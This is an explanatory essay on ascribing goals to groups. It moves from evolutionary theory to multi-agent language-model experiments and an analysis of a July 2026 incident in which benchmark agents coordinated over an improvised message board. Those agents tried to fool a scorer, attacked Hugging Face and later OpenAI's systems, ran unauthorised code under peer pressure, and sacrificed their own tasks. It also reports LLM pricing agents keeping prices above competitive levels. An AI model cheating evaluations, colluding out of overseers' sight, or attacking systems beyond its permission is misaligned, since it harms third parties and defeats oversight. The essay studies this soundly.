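The partial change is how much average fitness would change if some variants became more common but each variant's average effect stayed the same.

### How selection can lower average fitness

A prisoner's dilemma shows why the distinction matters. Suppose animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have three offspring each, and two defectors have one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has five offspring and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave like their parent. If 90% of the animals cooperate at the start, the average numbers of offspring are

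cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.70

defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.60

everyone: 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 4.60 = 2.89.

Defectors leave more offspring, so their share grows.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.90 | 3.53 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
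| 7 | 5% | 0.16 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 9 | Under 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Defectors do better than cooperators in every generation, yet average fitness falls from 2.89 to 1. Someone who assumed that selection aims at the highest average fitness would have wrongly predicted that cooperators take over. The rule that variants leaving more offspring become more common gives the correct prediction.

Fisher's theorem still holds. In the first generation, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.60 − 2.70)² ≈ 0.325, and dividing it by the average of 2.89 gives a partial change of about +0.112. If cooperators and defectors kept having 2.70 and 4.60 offspring, the growing share of defectors would raise the average by exactly that much. But both numbers fall as cooperators become scarcer, which lowers the average by about 0.187. The total change is therefore about −0.075.

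Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether the partial change is the part due to selection. Birch argues that it isn't, because selection changes how common each variant is, and this can change the variants' average effects. In the example, both types have fewer offspring because selection has made defectors more common. Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment, if the environment is taken to include all the other genes in the population. Birch replies that an environment defined this way can't stay constant when selection itself changes it. The biologist Alan Grafen's *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* defends Fisher's idea as robust and simple. Whoever is right, the theorem doesn't provide the total change, which a forecaster needs to know whether the population will thrive.

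Average fitness can also fall when animals don't affect one another. Birch cites a 1964 model by Patrick Moran in which fitness depends on two genes. Parents with a good combination of variants may pass on only part of it, and a variant that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it with a different variant of the other gene. Average fitness does reliably rise in simpler models, in which a single gene affects survival, mating is random, and no variant's effect depends on how common it is.

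Selection can fail the consistency test. Suppose type A outbreeds type B, B outbreeds C, and C outbreeds A. If a few A arrived in a population of B, A would replace B. In the same way, C would then replace A, and B would replace C. No stable ranking of the three types could explain these changes, just as none could explain the club's votes on its paintings.

### Grafen's project

Grafen has tried to justify the other ascription, which treats the organism as the agent. His formal Darwinism project aims to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) defines it as the number of offspring an individual would have without social interactions, plus the effects of its actions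 on everyone's offspring, including its own. Each effect is weighted by the individual's relatedness to the one affected, which is 1 for itself, ½ for a full sibling, and 0 for a random member of the population.

Hamilton's rule follows from this. A trait that costs its bearer c offspring and gives another individual b more will spread if

r × b > c,

where r is their relatedness. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more meets the condition, because ½ × 3 is greater than 1. If it did the same for a stranger, r would be 0 and the trait would not spread.

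Grafen's proofs connect two models, much as the causal abstraction test does. One is the Price equation with fair inheritance. The other is an optimisation problem in which each organism has a set of possible traits and a quantity to maximise. Grafen proved that if every organism has the best available trait, then no organism does better than any other, and no available trait would spread if it appeared. The reverse also holds. If all organisms do equally badly, there are no differences to select, but a better trait would spread if it appeared. If some organisms do better than others, each gene variant changes in frequency according to its covariance with success.

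Birch accepts these proofs but denies that they show where evolution will stop. One of his examples is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection from malaria, while people with two copies have the disease. Suppose that children with no copies are 80% as likely to survive as children with one, and that children with two copies never survive. The population then settles when the variant makes up a sixth of all copies of the gene. It is stable there, even though only 28% of newborns have one copy, which maximises their chance of survival, and 69% have none.

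A population in which everyone has the best trait can also be unstable. If every adult had one copy, they would all be equally fit, and in Grafen's terms there would be no scope for selection. But with random mating, a quarter of their children would have no copies and a quarter would have two. Someone who used the optimisation problem to predict the next generation would expect no change, and would be wrong about half the children.

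Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, raise a related objection. Grafen's results would still be true even if such genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were badly adapted, so they can't be a reason to expect organisms to be well adapted. Grafen calls the obstacles exceptional, but Okasha and Paternotte reply that genes often modify one another's effects. They allow that the success of research that assumes maximisation may show that the obstacles are rare, but then this success justifies the assumption, and Grafen's proofs add nothing to that justification.

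The proofs also assume that no mutation occurs and that all organisms face the same challenges. Grafen's first version excluded social behaviour. A 2006 version includes it by using inclusive fitness, but still excludes cases in which a trait's success depends on how common it is, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Birch recommends looking for conditions under which organisms maximise fitness, and then checking whether those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. The two sides have since moved closer together. Levin and Grafen accept Birch's point that inclusive fitness is hard to define for every case. For example, if two hunters together catch more than twice what one would alone, it is unclear how much of the extra to credit to each. Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that works well when the effects of individuals' behaviour on fitness simply add up.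 A biologist can use it to predict how many eggs a bird will lay, or how much food a cub will leave for its sibling, often without knowing anything about the genes involved.

Biologists still disagree about which quantity organisms seem to maximise. Some have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help and harm an organism receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that folk inclusive fitness alone doesn't predict the direction of selection. They, too, describe the idea that organisms seem designed to maximise fitness as a useful approximation. A biologist can reasonably ascribe this goal to an organism as a working assumption, provided they check the prediction and drop the goal for traits that don't fit it.

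### Did animals evolve to restrain their breeding?

Some biologists ascribed a goal to groups of animals, and this led them to a prediction that others could test. In the 1960s, Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals have evolved social behaviour that keeps their numbers down. Sterelny explains in *Return of the group* that Wynne-Edwards reasoned that populations without such behaviour tend to use up their food and die out, leaving those that have it.

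Hamilton's rule shows why we shouldn't generally expect animals to limit their breeding for the good of the group. Suppose an owl raises one chick fewer, which leaves enough voles for three more chicks in nearby nests. The group gains two chicks. But if the owl's relatedness to its neighbours is only 0.1, then relatedness times benefit (r × b) is 0.3, which is less than the cost of 1. Owls that don't hold back will eat the spare voles and leave more offspring. The ornithologist David Lack argued that laying fewer eggs can benefit the parent itself, so slow breeding is not evidence that an animal is holding back for the group.

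Selection between groups can still matter in some conditions. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, it works best when groups are small, their members are close relatives, few animals move between groups, and groups that fail die out completely. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature.

In laboratory experiments published in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade created conditions favourable to selection between colonies of flour beetles. He kept many separate colonies and counted the adults every 37 days. In one series he used the largest colonies to found the next set, and in another he used the smallest. A control series had no selection between colonies. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 adults in the series selected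 for large size and 20 in the series selected for small size. Selection among individual beetles reduced the control colonies from over 200 adults to about 50.

Group selection therefore worked, but adults in the series selected for small colonies evolved to eat more of the colony's eggs and larvae, which is not what the idea of restraint suggests. Changes in how many eggs the beetles laid and how fast the young developed also contributed to the differences between the series. Someone who ascribed the goal of staying small to these colonies would have predicted the fall in numbers, but would have had no reason, from the goal alone, to expect cannibalism rather than peaceful restraint. Wade also acted as an optimizer that wild populations lack, by comparing the colonies and choosing among them.

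Other experiments show that even a breeder with a clear goal can get the opposite result. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles that tended to leave their colony produced beetles that left less often. The traits depended on how individuals affected one another. For example, a plant might have large leaves partly because it shades its neighbours. If its offspring were grown together, they would shade one another.

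### Predicting resistance without a goal

Biologists can predict resistance to drugs and pesticides well without ascribing a goal to anything. In 1945, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant. This prediction requires only that some microbes survive a drug better than others and that their descendants inherit the difference.

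Suppose one bacterium in a million resists a drug, and each dose kills 99.9% of the susceptible bacteria but none of the resistant ones. Each dose then multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by 1,000. Resistant bacteria make up about one in 1,000 of the survivors after one dose, half after two, and 99.9% after three.

The same reasoning shows how to prevent resistance. Imagine an infection of a billion bacteria and two drugs, each of which one bacterium in a million can resist. If a doctor gives one drug, about 1,000 bacteria will survive it. If these multiply to a billion before the doctor tries the other drug, about 1,000 of them will resist both. But if the doctor gives both drugs at the start, only one bacterium in a trillion can survive, so in about 999 patients out of 1,000, no bacteria will survive. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs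 at once. Someone who knew only that the bacteria "want to survive" could not work out how much it matters whether the drugs are given together or one after the other.

Farmers use similar reasoning when they grow crops that produce an insecticide. They often plant some ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects can survive and mate with the few resistant ones. If an insect needs two copies of a gene variant to be resistant, most of the offspring will be susceptible. This result depends on how insects inherit resistance, and ascribing a goal to natural selection leaves that out.

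Biologists often can't tell when a resistant mutant will first appear, or whether one is possible at all. They can predict more reliably what will happen once it exists.

When a drug starts to kill bacteria, resistant bacteria become more common, and the population may change back when the drug is gone. Like the marble, the population follows the same rule throughout, though its changes could look like the pursuit of survival. Once treatment ends, a population that aimed to survive in the long run would have a reason to keep its resistance in case the drug came back. Under the rule, if resistant bacteria leave 10% fewer descendants per generation without the drug, they would fall from 99.9% of the population to half in about 66 generations. Resistance often lasts longer than this in practice, but the rule can explain that too, because further mutations can remove the disadvantage of being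 resistant.

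## Applying the tests to experimental groups of language models

Researchers can intervene on a group of language models in ways that are impossible with an economy or a species. They can rerun the group from the same starting point, swap one member for another, or rewrite what a member was told. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a message board, but most agents in the experiments below can influence one another only through their choices.

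### Four explanations of joint behaviour

Suppose ten AI agents are working on a software project, and they all name their files in the same style. Someone may have told them all to use it (a shared instruction). They may be copies of one model that picked up the style in training (shared training). Each agent may be copying the file names the others use (mutual adjustment). Or the group may have the goal of keeping the project consistent.

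An observer can intervene to find out which explanation is right, although several may be true at once.

| Intervention | Shared instruction | Shared training | Mutual adjustment | Goal of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell one agent to use another style | Only that agent changes | Only that agent changes | The others may drift towards its style | The others restore consistency, even at a cost to themselves |
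| Replace half the agents with a different model | All keep the same style | The two halves differ | The two halves converge | The two halves converge |
| Hide the agents' files from one another | All keep the same style | All keep the same style | Styles drift apart | Styles drift apart unless the agents find another way to coordinate |

Mutual adjustment is the hardest to tell apart from a group goal. The two differ most clearly when serving the group would leave a member worse off.

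### A guessing game that requires different roles

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50 without seeing the others' guesses or knowing the size of the group. The agents then learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

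A group whose members all reason alike will usually get stuck. Suppose the target is 127 and each of ten agents guesses the midpoint of its remaining range. They all guess 25, and the total of 250 is too high. Then they all guess 12, and the total of 120 is too low. After a few more rounds, only 12 and 13 remain, and the total alternates between 120 and 130. To reach 127, seven agents must guess 13 while three guess 12.

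Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, an OpenAI model, under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing midpoints. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. All three told each agent that its goal was to help the group reach the number.

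### Information that only a pair carries

Riedl used information theory to test whether a group acted as a unit or as a collection of individuals. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents must choose numbers that add up to 25, and each tosses a coin to choose between 12 and 13.

| First agent | Second agent | Total | Result |
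|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 24 | Wrong |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | Right |
| 13 | 12 | 25 | Right |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | Wrong |

The pair is right half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the result. Either agent's guess alone leaves the chance of success at one half, so it carries 0 bits about the result. Both guesses together determine the result, so they carry 1 bit. Information that agents carry only jointly is called synergy. If both agents instead copied the same coin flip, either guess would reveal the total, and the information would be redundant.

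Synergy is not evidence of a shared goal by itself, since these two agents are only tossing coins. Riedl therefore measured information about what a group would do next, in three ways:

- how much two agents' guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone;
- how much the group's error reveals about its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess reveals about it;
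- how much the guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error.

Even these measures can pick up synergy in a group whose members ignore one another, because each member's next guess depends on feedback that everyone's guesses determine. Riedl therefore compared the results with shuffled data. Shuffling which agent made which guess removes any lasting roles, and shuffling the timing removes any response from one round to the next.

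### What the groups did

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses help to predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between members | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |

Pairs showed the least synergy under the third prompt, but it was the only prompt under which the members' guesses helped predict the group's performance. Riedl concludes that these groups had become integrated, goal-directed units, whereas the synergy in groups given the plain prompt did not serve the task.

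The evidence for this is mixed. On the measure that uses the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the case for synergy on that measure depends on pooling the groups. Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that only guess midpoints, which is the right rival description. When this analysis sorted guesses into three levels rather than two, only the third prompt produced more synergy than the simulated agents did. But when Riedl instead corrected the same data for time trends, the third prompt was the only one that did not produce significant synergy, which Riedl attributes to sparse data.

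The three prompts also made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. They succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
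| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Groups of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly swung between guessing too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in loops reasoning about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

The larger models pass the prediction test against identical midpoint guessers, which can reach the target only when it is divisible by ten. They might not pass against midpoint guessers that vary at random, since some of them would reach the target by chance. In Riedl's preliminary runs, making GPT-4.1's answers more random raised the odds of success.

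Even a clear pass would not show that the group had developed a goal of its own, because the prompt gave every member that goal. Mutual adjustment could explain how some groups divided the work. Riedl did not mix models within a group or change one member's instruction.

Riedl adds that the study covers a single task, that estimating information from short runs is difficult, and that measures based on pairs of agents miss synergy among larger sets. Synergy also arises in very simple systems, so it doesn't imply sophisticated thought. The study also doesn't show that a group outperforms a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose testing this by giving the group and the single agent the same computing budget.

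### Conventions nobody asked for

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied agents that had no group task. In their naming game, 24 copies of a language model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own points and listed its last five meetings, but didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by the 15th round, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer.

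Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may have read about such games in training and be reproducing the known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that training data could shape the outcome, but deny that this rules out genuine group dynamics.

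A newer replication suggests that both sides are partly right. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports that conventions formed in 10 of 12 openly available models. At first every agent saw the names in the same order, and copies of a model seemed to agree because they already favoured the same name. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, copies of seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. So shared training seems to explain much of the speed, while mutual adjustment lets the agents agree even when their lists are in different orders. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so the order of names can't explain their result.

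Conventions can also be fragile. Bin Tareaf reports that one model, Phi-3, formed them in 90% of runs when its persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was written as a table.

### A bias that appears only in company

The populations studied by Flint Ashery and colleagues also favoured some letters over others, even when their members had no initial preference. Given a choice between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By its third meeting, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and populations tended to settle on M.

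The bias came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match both times went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q, then M, went back to Q only 45% of the time. The researchers could measure this by giving a single agent those histories. The bias doesn't appear in an agent's first choice, but an observer can still predict it from the members without ascribing a preference to the group.

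### Does the population want to agree?

A convention should form whether the population has the goal of agreeing or each agent only tries to match its next partner. An intervention by Flint Ashery and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. After a population had settled on one name, they added agents that always used the other. If the population's goal were for everyone to agree, it would have a reason to switch names even if there were only one such agent, because full agreement would otherwise be impossible. An agent that only wants to match its next partner should keep using the majority's name until it meets enough dissenters.

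The populations behaved more like the second description. They usually switched names only when the dissenters passed a threshold, which ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the name. If agreement were a population's only goal, the name should not matter. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on the less favoured name even abandoned it when there were no dissenters. The populations therefore fail the adaptation test for the goal of agreeing, although their members adapt to one another.

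Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, removed the points too. Their prompt offered no reward and didn't mention agreement. They mixed three models from the same family and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model. In all seven families, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label. When they mixed three similar-sized models from different families, the population settled on the three labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance.

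A rule without a goal explains much of this. If 12 of the 20 labels in an agent's memory are the same, an agent that reflected its memory would say that label 60% of the time. Language models say it more often than that, and larger models exaggerate the majority more. Minegishi and colleagues used this tendency to define a quantity that tends to fall as the population converges. No agent aims to minimise this quantity, just as no driver aims to minimise the sum that drivers collectively minimise when they choose between a bridge and a ring road. In the Gemma 4 family of models, 78% of populations reached the state where the quantity is lowest. Modelling the population as a single decision-maker who minimises it would therefore be only a rough causal abstraction, and an observer would learn no more from it than from the rule.

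### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing agents are a more worrying case, because their joint behaviour can harm people outside the group. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

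If each seller maximized its profit for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than 1.47, and sometimes more than 1.92. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average. Each seller's profit averaged 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

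Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices, which were highest when the prompt stressed profit a second time and lower when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound runs and replaced an agent's notes. Notes about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 5% of the monopolist's markup, and notes about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. Agents with the first prompt also responded more strongly to each other's prices. When a rival had charged a dollar more in one period, they charged about 10 cents more in the next, compared with 2 cents for agents with the second prompt.

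The proposed group goal is to maximize joint profit. This goal predicts high prices better than one-period competition does, but high prices could also arise if each seller seeks its own long-run profit and expects retaliation if it undercuts. Fish and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by giving the sellers different prompts. Both sellers still charged more than 1.47, but the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than the other. A monopolist would have charged 1.92 for both products. The pair therefore fails the causal abstraction test for this goal, and mutual adjustment is the better explanation.

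In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried more interventions, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to value future profits and gave short-sighted agents no such instruction.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
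| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Hiding some data from one seller weakens the threat of retaliation, because a seller can't punish price cuts it doesn't see. It would not remove the sellers' reason to keep prices high if they shared the goal of joint profit. The fall from 22% to 7% therefore supports mutual adjustment over a shared goal. The result for different-sized models is less informative, because their training may have been similar.

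Prices can stay high even when sellers don't track each other. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which all buyers choose the cheaper seller. Most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost, but two copies of one program, each tracking only its own profits, kept prices near the maximum. Language model agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each period. They moved towards competition when they saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. An observer who knew only the model and its instructions could therefore have predicted the wrong outcome.

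### An intervention that would single out a group goal

Changing one member's behaviour and watching the others compensate is not enough to show that the group has a goal. Suppose an experimenter fixes one agent's guess at 50 in the guessing game with a target of 127. The other nine guesses must then total 77, and even midpoint guessers who ignore one another would come down to 8 or 9 each, because they would get feedback that the total was too high.

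A better test would make the group's success costly to a member. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and buyers will take ten units at any price up to $10. One seller's costs are $2 a unit and the other's are $5. If they both charge $10 and split the sales, their profits are

5 × $8 + 5 × $5 = $65.

If the higher-cost seller withdraws, the other makes 10 × $8 = $80. A pair with the goal of joint profit would choose this even though the higher-cost seller would lose $25, but sellers that each pursue their own profit and can't pay one another would not. If the higher-cost seller withdrew without being told to help its rival, that would be much stronger evidence of a group goal than high prices. The experimenter would then have to repeat the test with two different models, in case both sellers had learned in training to help whoever they were paired with.

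## Applying the tests to the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Observers have only a record of one run from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because nobody set up the attack to test for a group goal. The fullest outside account is by Wijk and colleagues, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A test that many agents could not pass

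OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program using one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

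The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a request for help there, and others answered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files.

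Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they thought it could no longer pass. So they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

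The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting their flags. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the whole effort did not improve their scores. An observer who ascribed to them only the goal of passing would have expected them to submit their flags on the first night. Predicting their behavior requires ascribing a false belief as well as a goal, as with the mouse that follows a misleading smell of cheese.

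### Whether one agent ran the group

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs. If one agent had really made the decisions for all the others, ascribing a goal to the group would be easy, because the group's goal would be that agent's goal.

The supposed boss was an agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget, so the founder gave its notes to the newcomer. The newcomer compared several ways to fool the scorer and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

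Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, as its own activity fell and other coordinators became more active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 50%. Some of those agents might have done similar work anyway, since many were already pursuing these projects when the coordinator arrived.

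The coordinator's influence was clearest where a project would otherwise have lapsed. One line of experiments on the scorer had largely stopped after the morning of 9 July, and the coordinator revived it by appointing new leaders and telling them to recruit volunteers. But it didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had prompted the search for a way in, other agents found one, and still others took over the coordination. The coordinator sent some assignments and then seemed to stop pursuing the attack.

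Most messages weren't orders. Wijk and colleagues classified about 3,800 messages as coordination, compared with about 37,000 that shared information or ideas and 19,000 questions or requests. The group contained several influential optimizers, but none of them made decisions for the whole group, so it still counts as a distributed system.

### What the agents gave up for one another

The best evidence for a group goal is that some agents took risks that could benefit only the others. Some ran experiments on their own target programs, knowing that a failure would prevent them from finishing their task. Others gathered information about the scorer that would reach the board only after they had stopped running. One of these agents noted that it would never see the result and described the work as altruistic.

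Agents also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding, such as agents working only on their own tasks while urging others to do the general research.

These sacrifices resemble the test in which a seller with higher costs would have to withdraw for the good of the pair, but many of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly gone, and many volunteers believed they were poisoned. One that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent in this position would need only a slight inclination to help in order to volunteer.

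Some agents also gave in to pressure. One promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to honour its commitment, saying the result would save hundreds of others, and it apparently went ahead. An agent that already cared about the group's success as much as its own would have needed to be told about the others, but not reminded of its promise.

At least one agent held back when the risk to its own result was higher. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer had prepared one of its own, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its task. It thought the evidence was already good enough and that learning more wasn't worth the risk.

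### Changing course together

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files related to the attack.

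This would also happen if each agent wanted information about the scorer for itself and saw a promising lead, even though it looks like a single agent changing its mind. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
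| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting its target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents agreed about the scorer, which we would expect whether they shared one goal or each had a similar goal of its own. Only about a fifth of them mentioned helping others.

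The 533 agents were also far from typical. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the 198 benchmark tasks (out of 898) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents mostly came to the board because they were stuck, which is little evidence of what they wanted once they were there.

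Nor did all of them join in. OpenAI quotes agents that saw the attack, judged it unethical and kept out of it.

### Conflicts and the loss of the coordinators

The agents developed rules for working together that let them ask others to hold off, veto a plan or name an owner for a shared resource. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

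At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another asked everyone to wait, but someone overwrote its work anyway. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

Such conflicts are weak evidence against a group goal, because companies have them too. They are stronger evidence against modelling the group as a single decision-maker, which would have no reason to ignore its own request to wait.

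At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many runs ended at once, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All 11 of the agents that an AI classifier had rated as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning, and activity on the board fell sharply. This drop isn't evidence against a group goal either, since fewer agents do less work whatever their goals. The remaining agents filled the missing roles to some extent, since another agent was coordinating work on 13 July, and this is more informative than the drop in activity. The attack never recovered, but it had produced little that would help to fool the scorer, so a group that wanted to fool the scorer would have had a reason to move on.

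### The prediction test

One description of these events is "the group wanted to fool the scorer", and another is "many copies of similar models each wanted to pass". A third combines a selfish goal with some willingness to help. The table shows which events each description would have led an observer to expect.

| Event | The group wanted to fool the scorer | Each agent wanted to pass | Each agent wanted to pass and tended to help others |
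|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with different tasks looked for one general cheat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds switched to the Hugging Face lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents shared findings that could not help them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents with little to lose risked failing their tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent cancelled an experiment to protect its own result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents ignored requests to wait | No | Yes | Sometimes |

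The third description fits best, and it doesn't include a goal of the group's own. It is independently supported by OpenAI's account of the training. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels to communicate, and the training then reinforced this habit. Of the four explanations of joint behaviour, shared training and mutual adjustment therefore account for most of what happened.

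OpenAI's finding that agents adopted goals from one another favours the group description. It lists this among the four kinds of misbehaviour behind the incident. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access or information that might be useful to the collective. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval and a six-minute deadline. If many agents came to adopt goals this way, the description "each agent wanted to pass" would have become less accurate as the days went on. But OpenAI also says that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

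The result also depends on which goal the observer names. OpenAI's technical report says that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That is true if the objective was to gain access to Hugging Face, but not if it was to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that, by 13 July, the collective had found the general method it was looking for.

The third description has an unfair advantage because it was easy to choose once the events were known. A fairer comparison would use each description to predict events it was not fitted to. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, from 13 to 19 July, would be a good case, but it fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues examined.

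### What the other tests can decide

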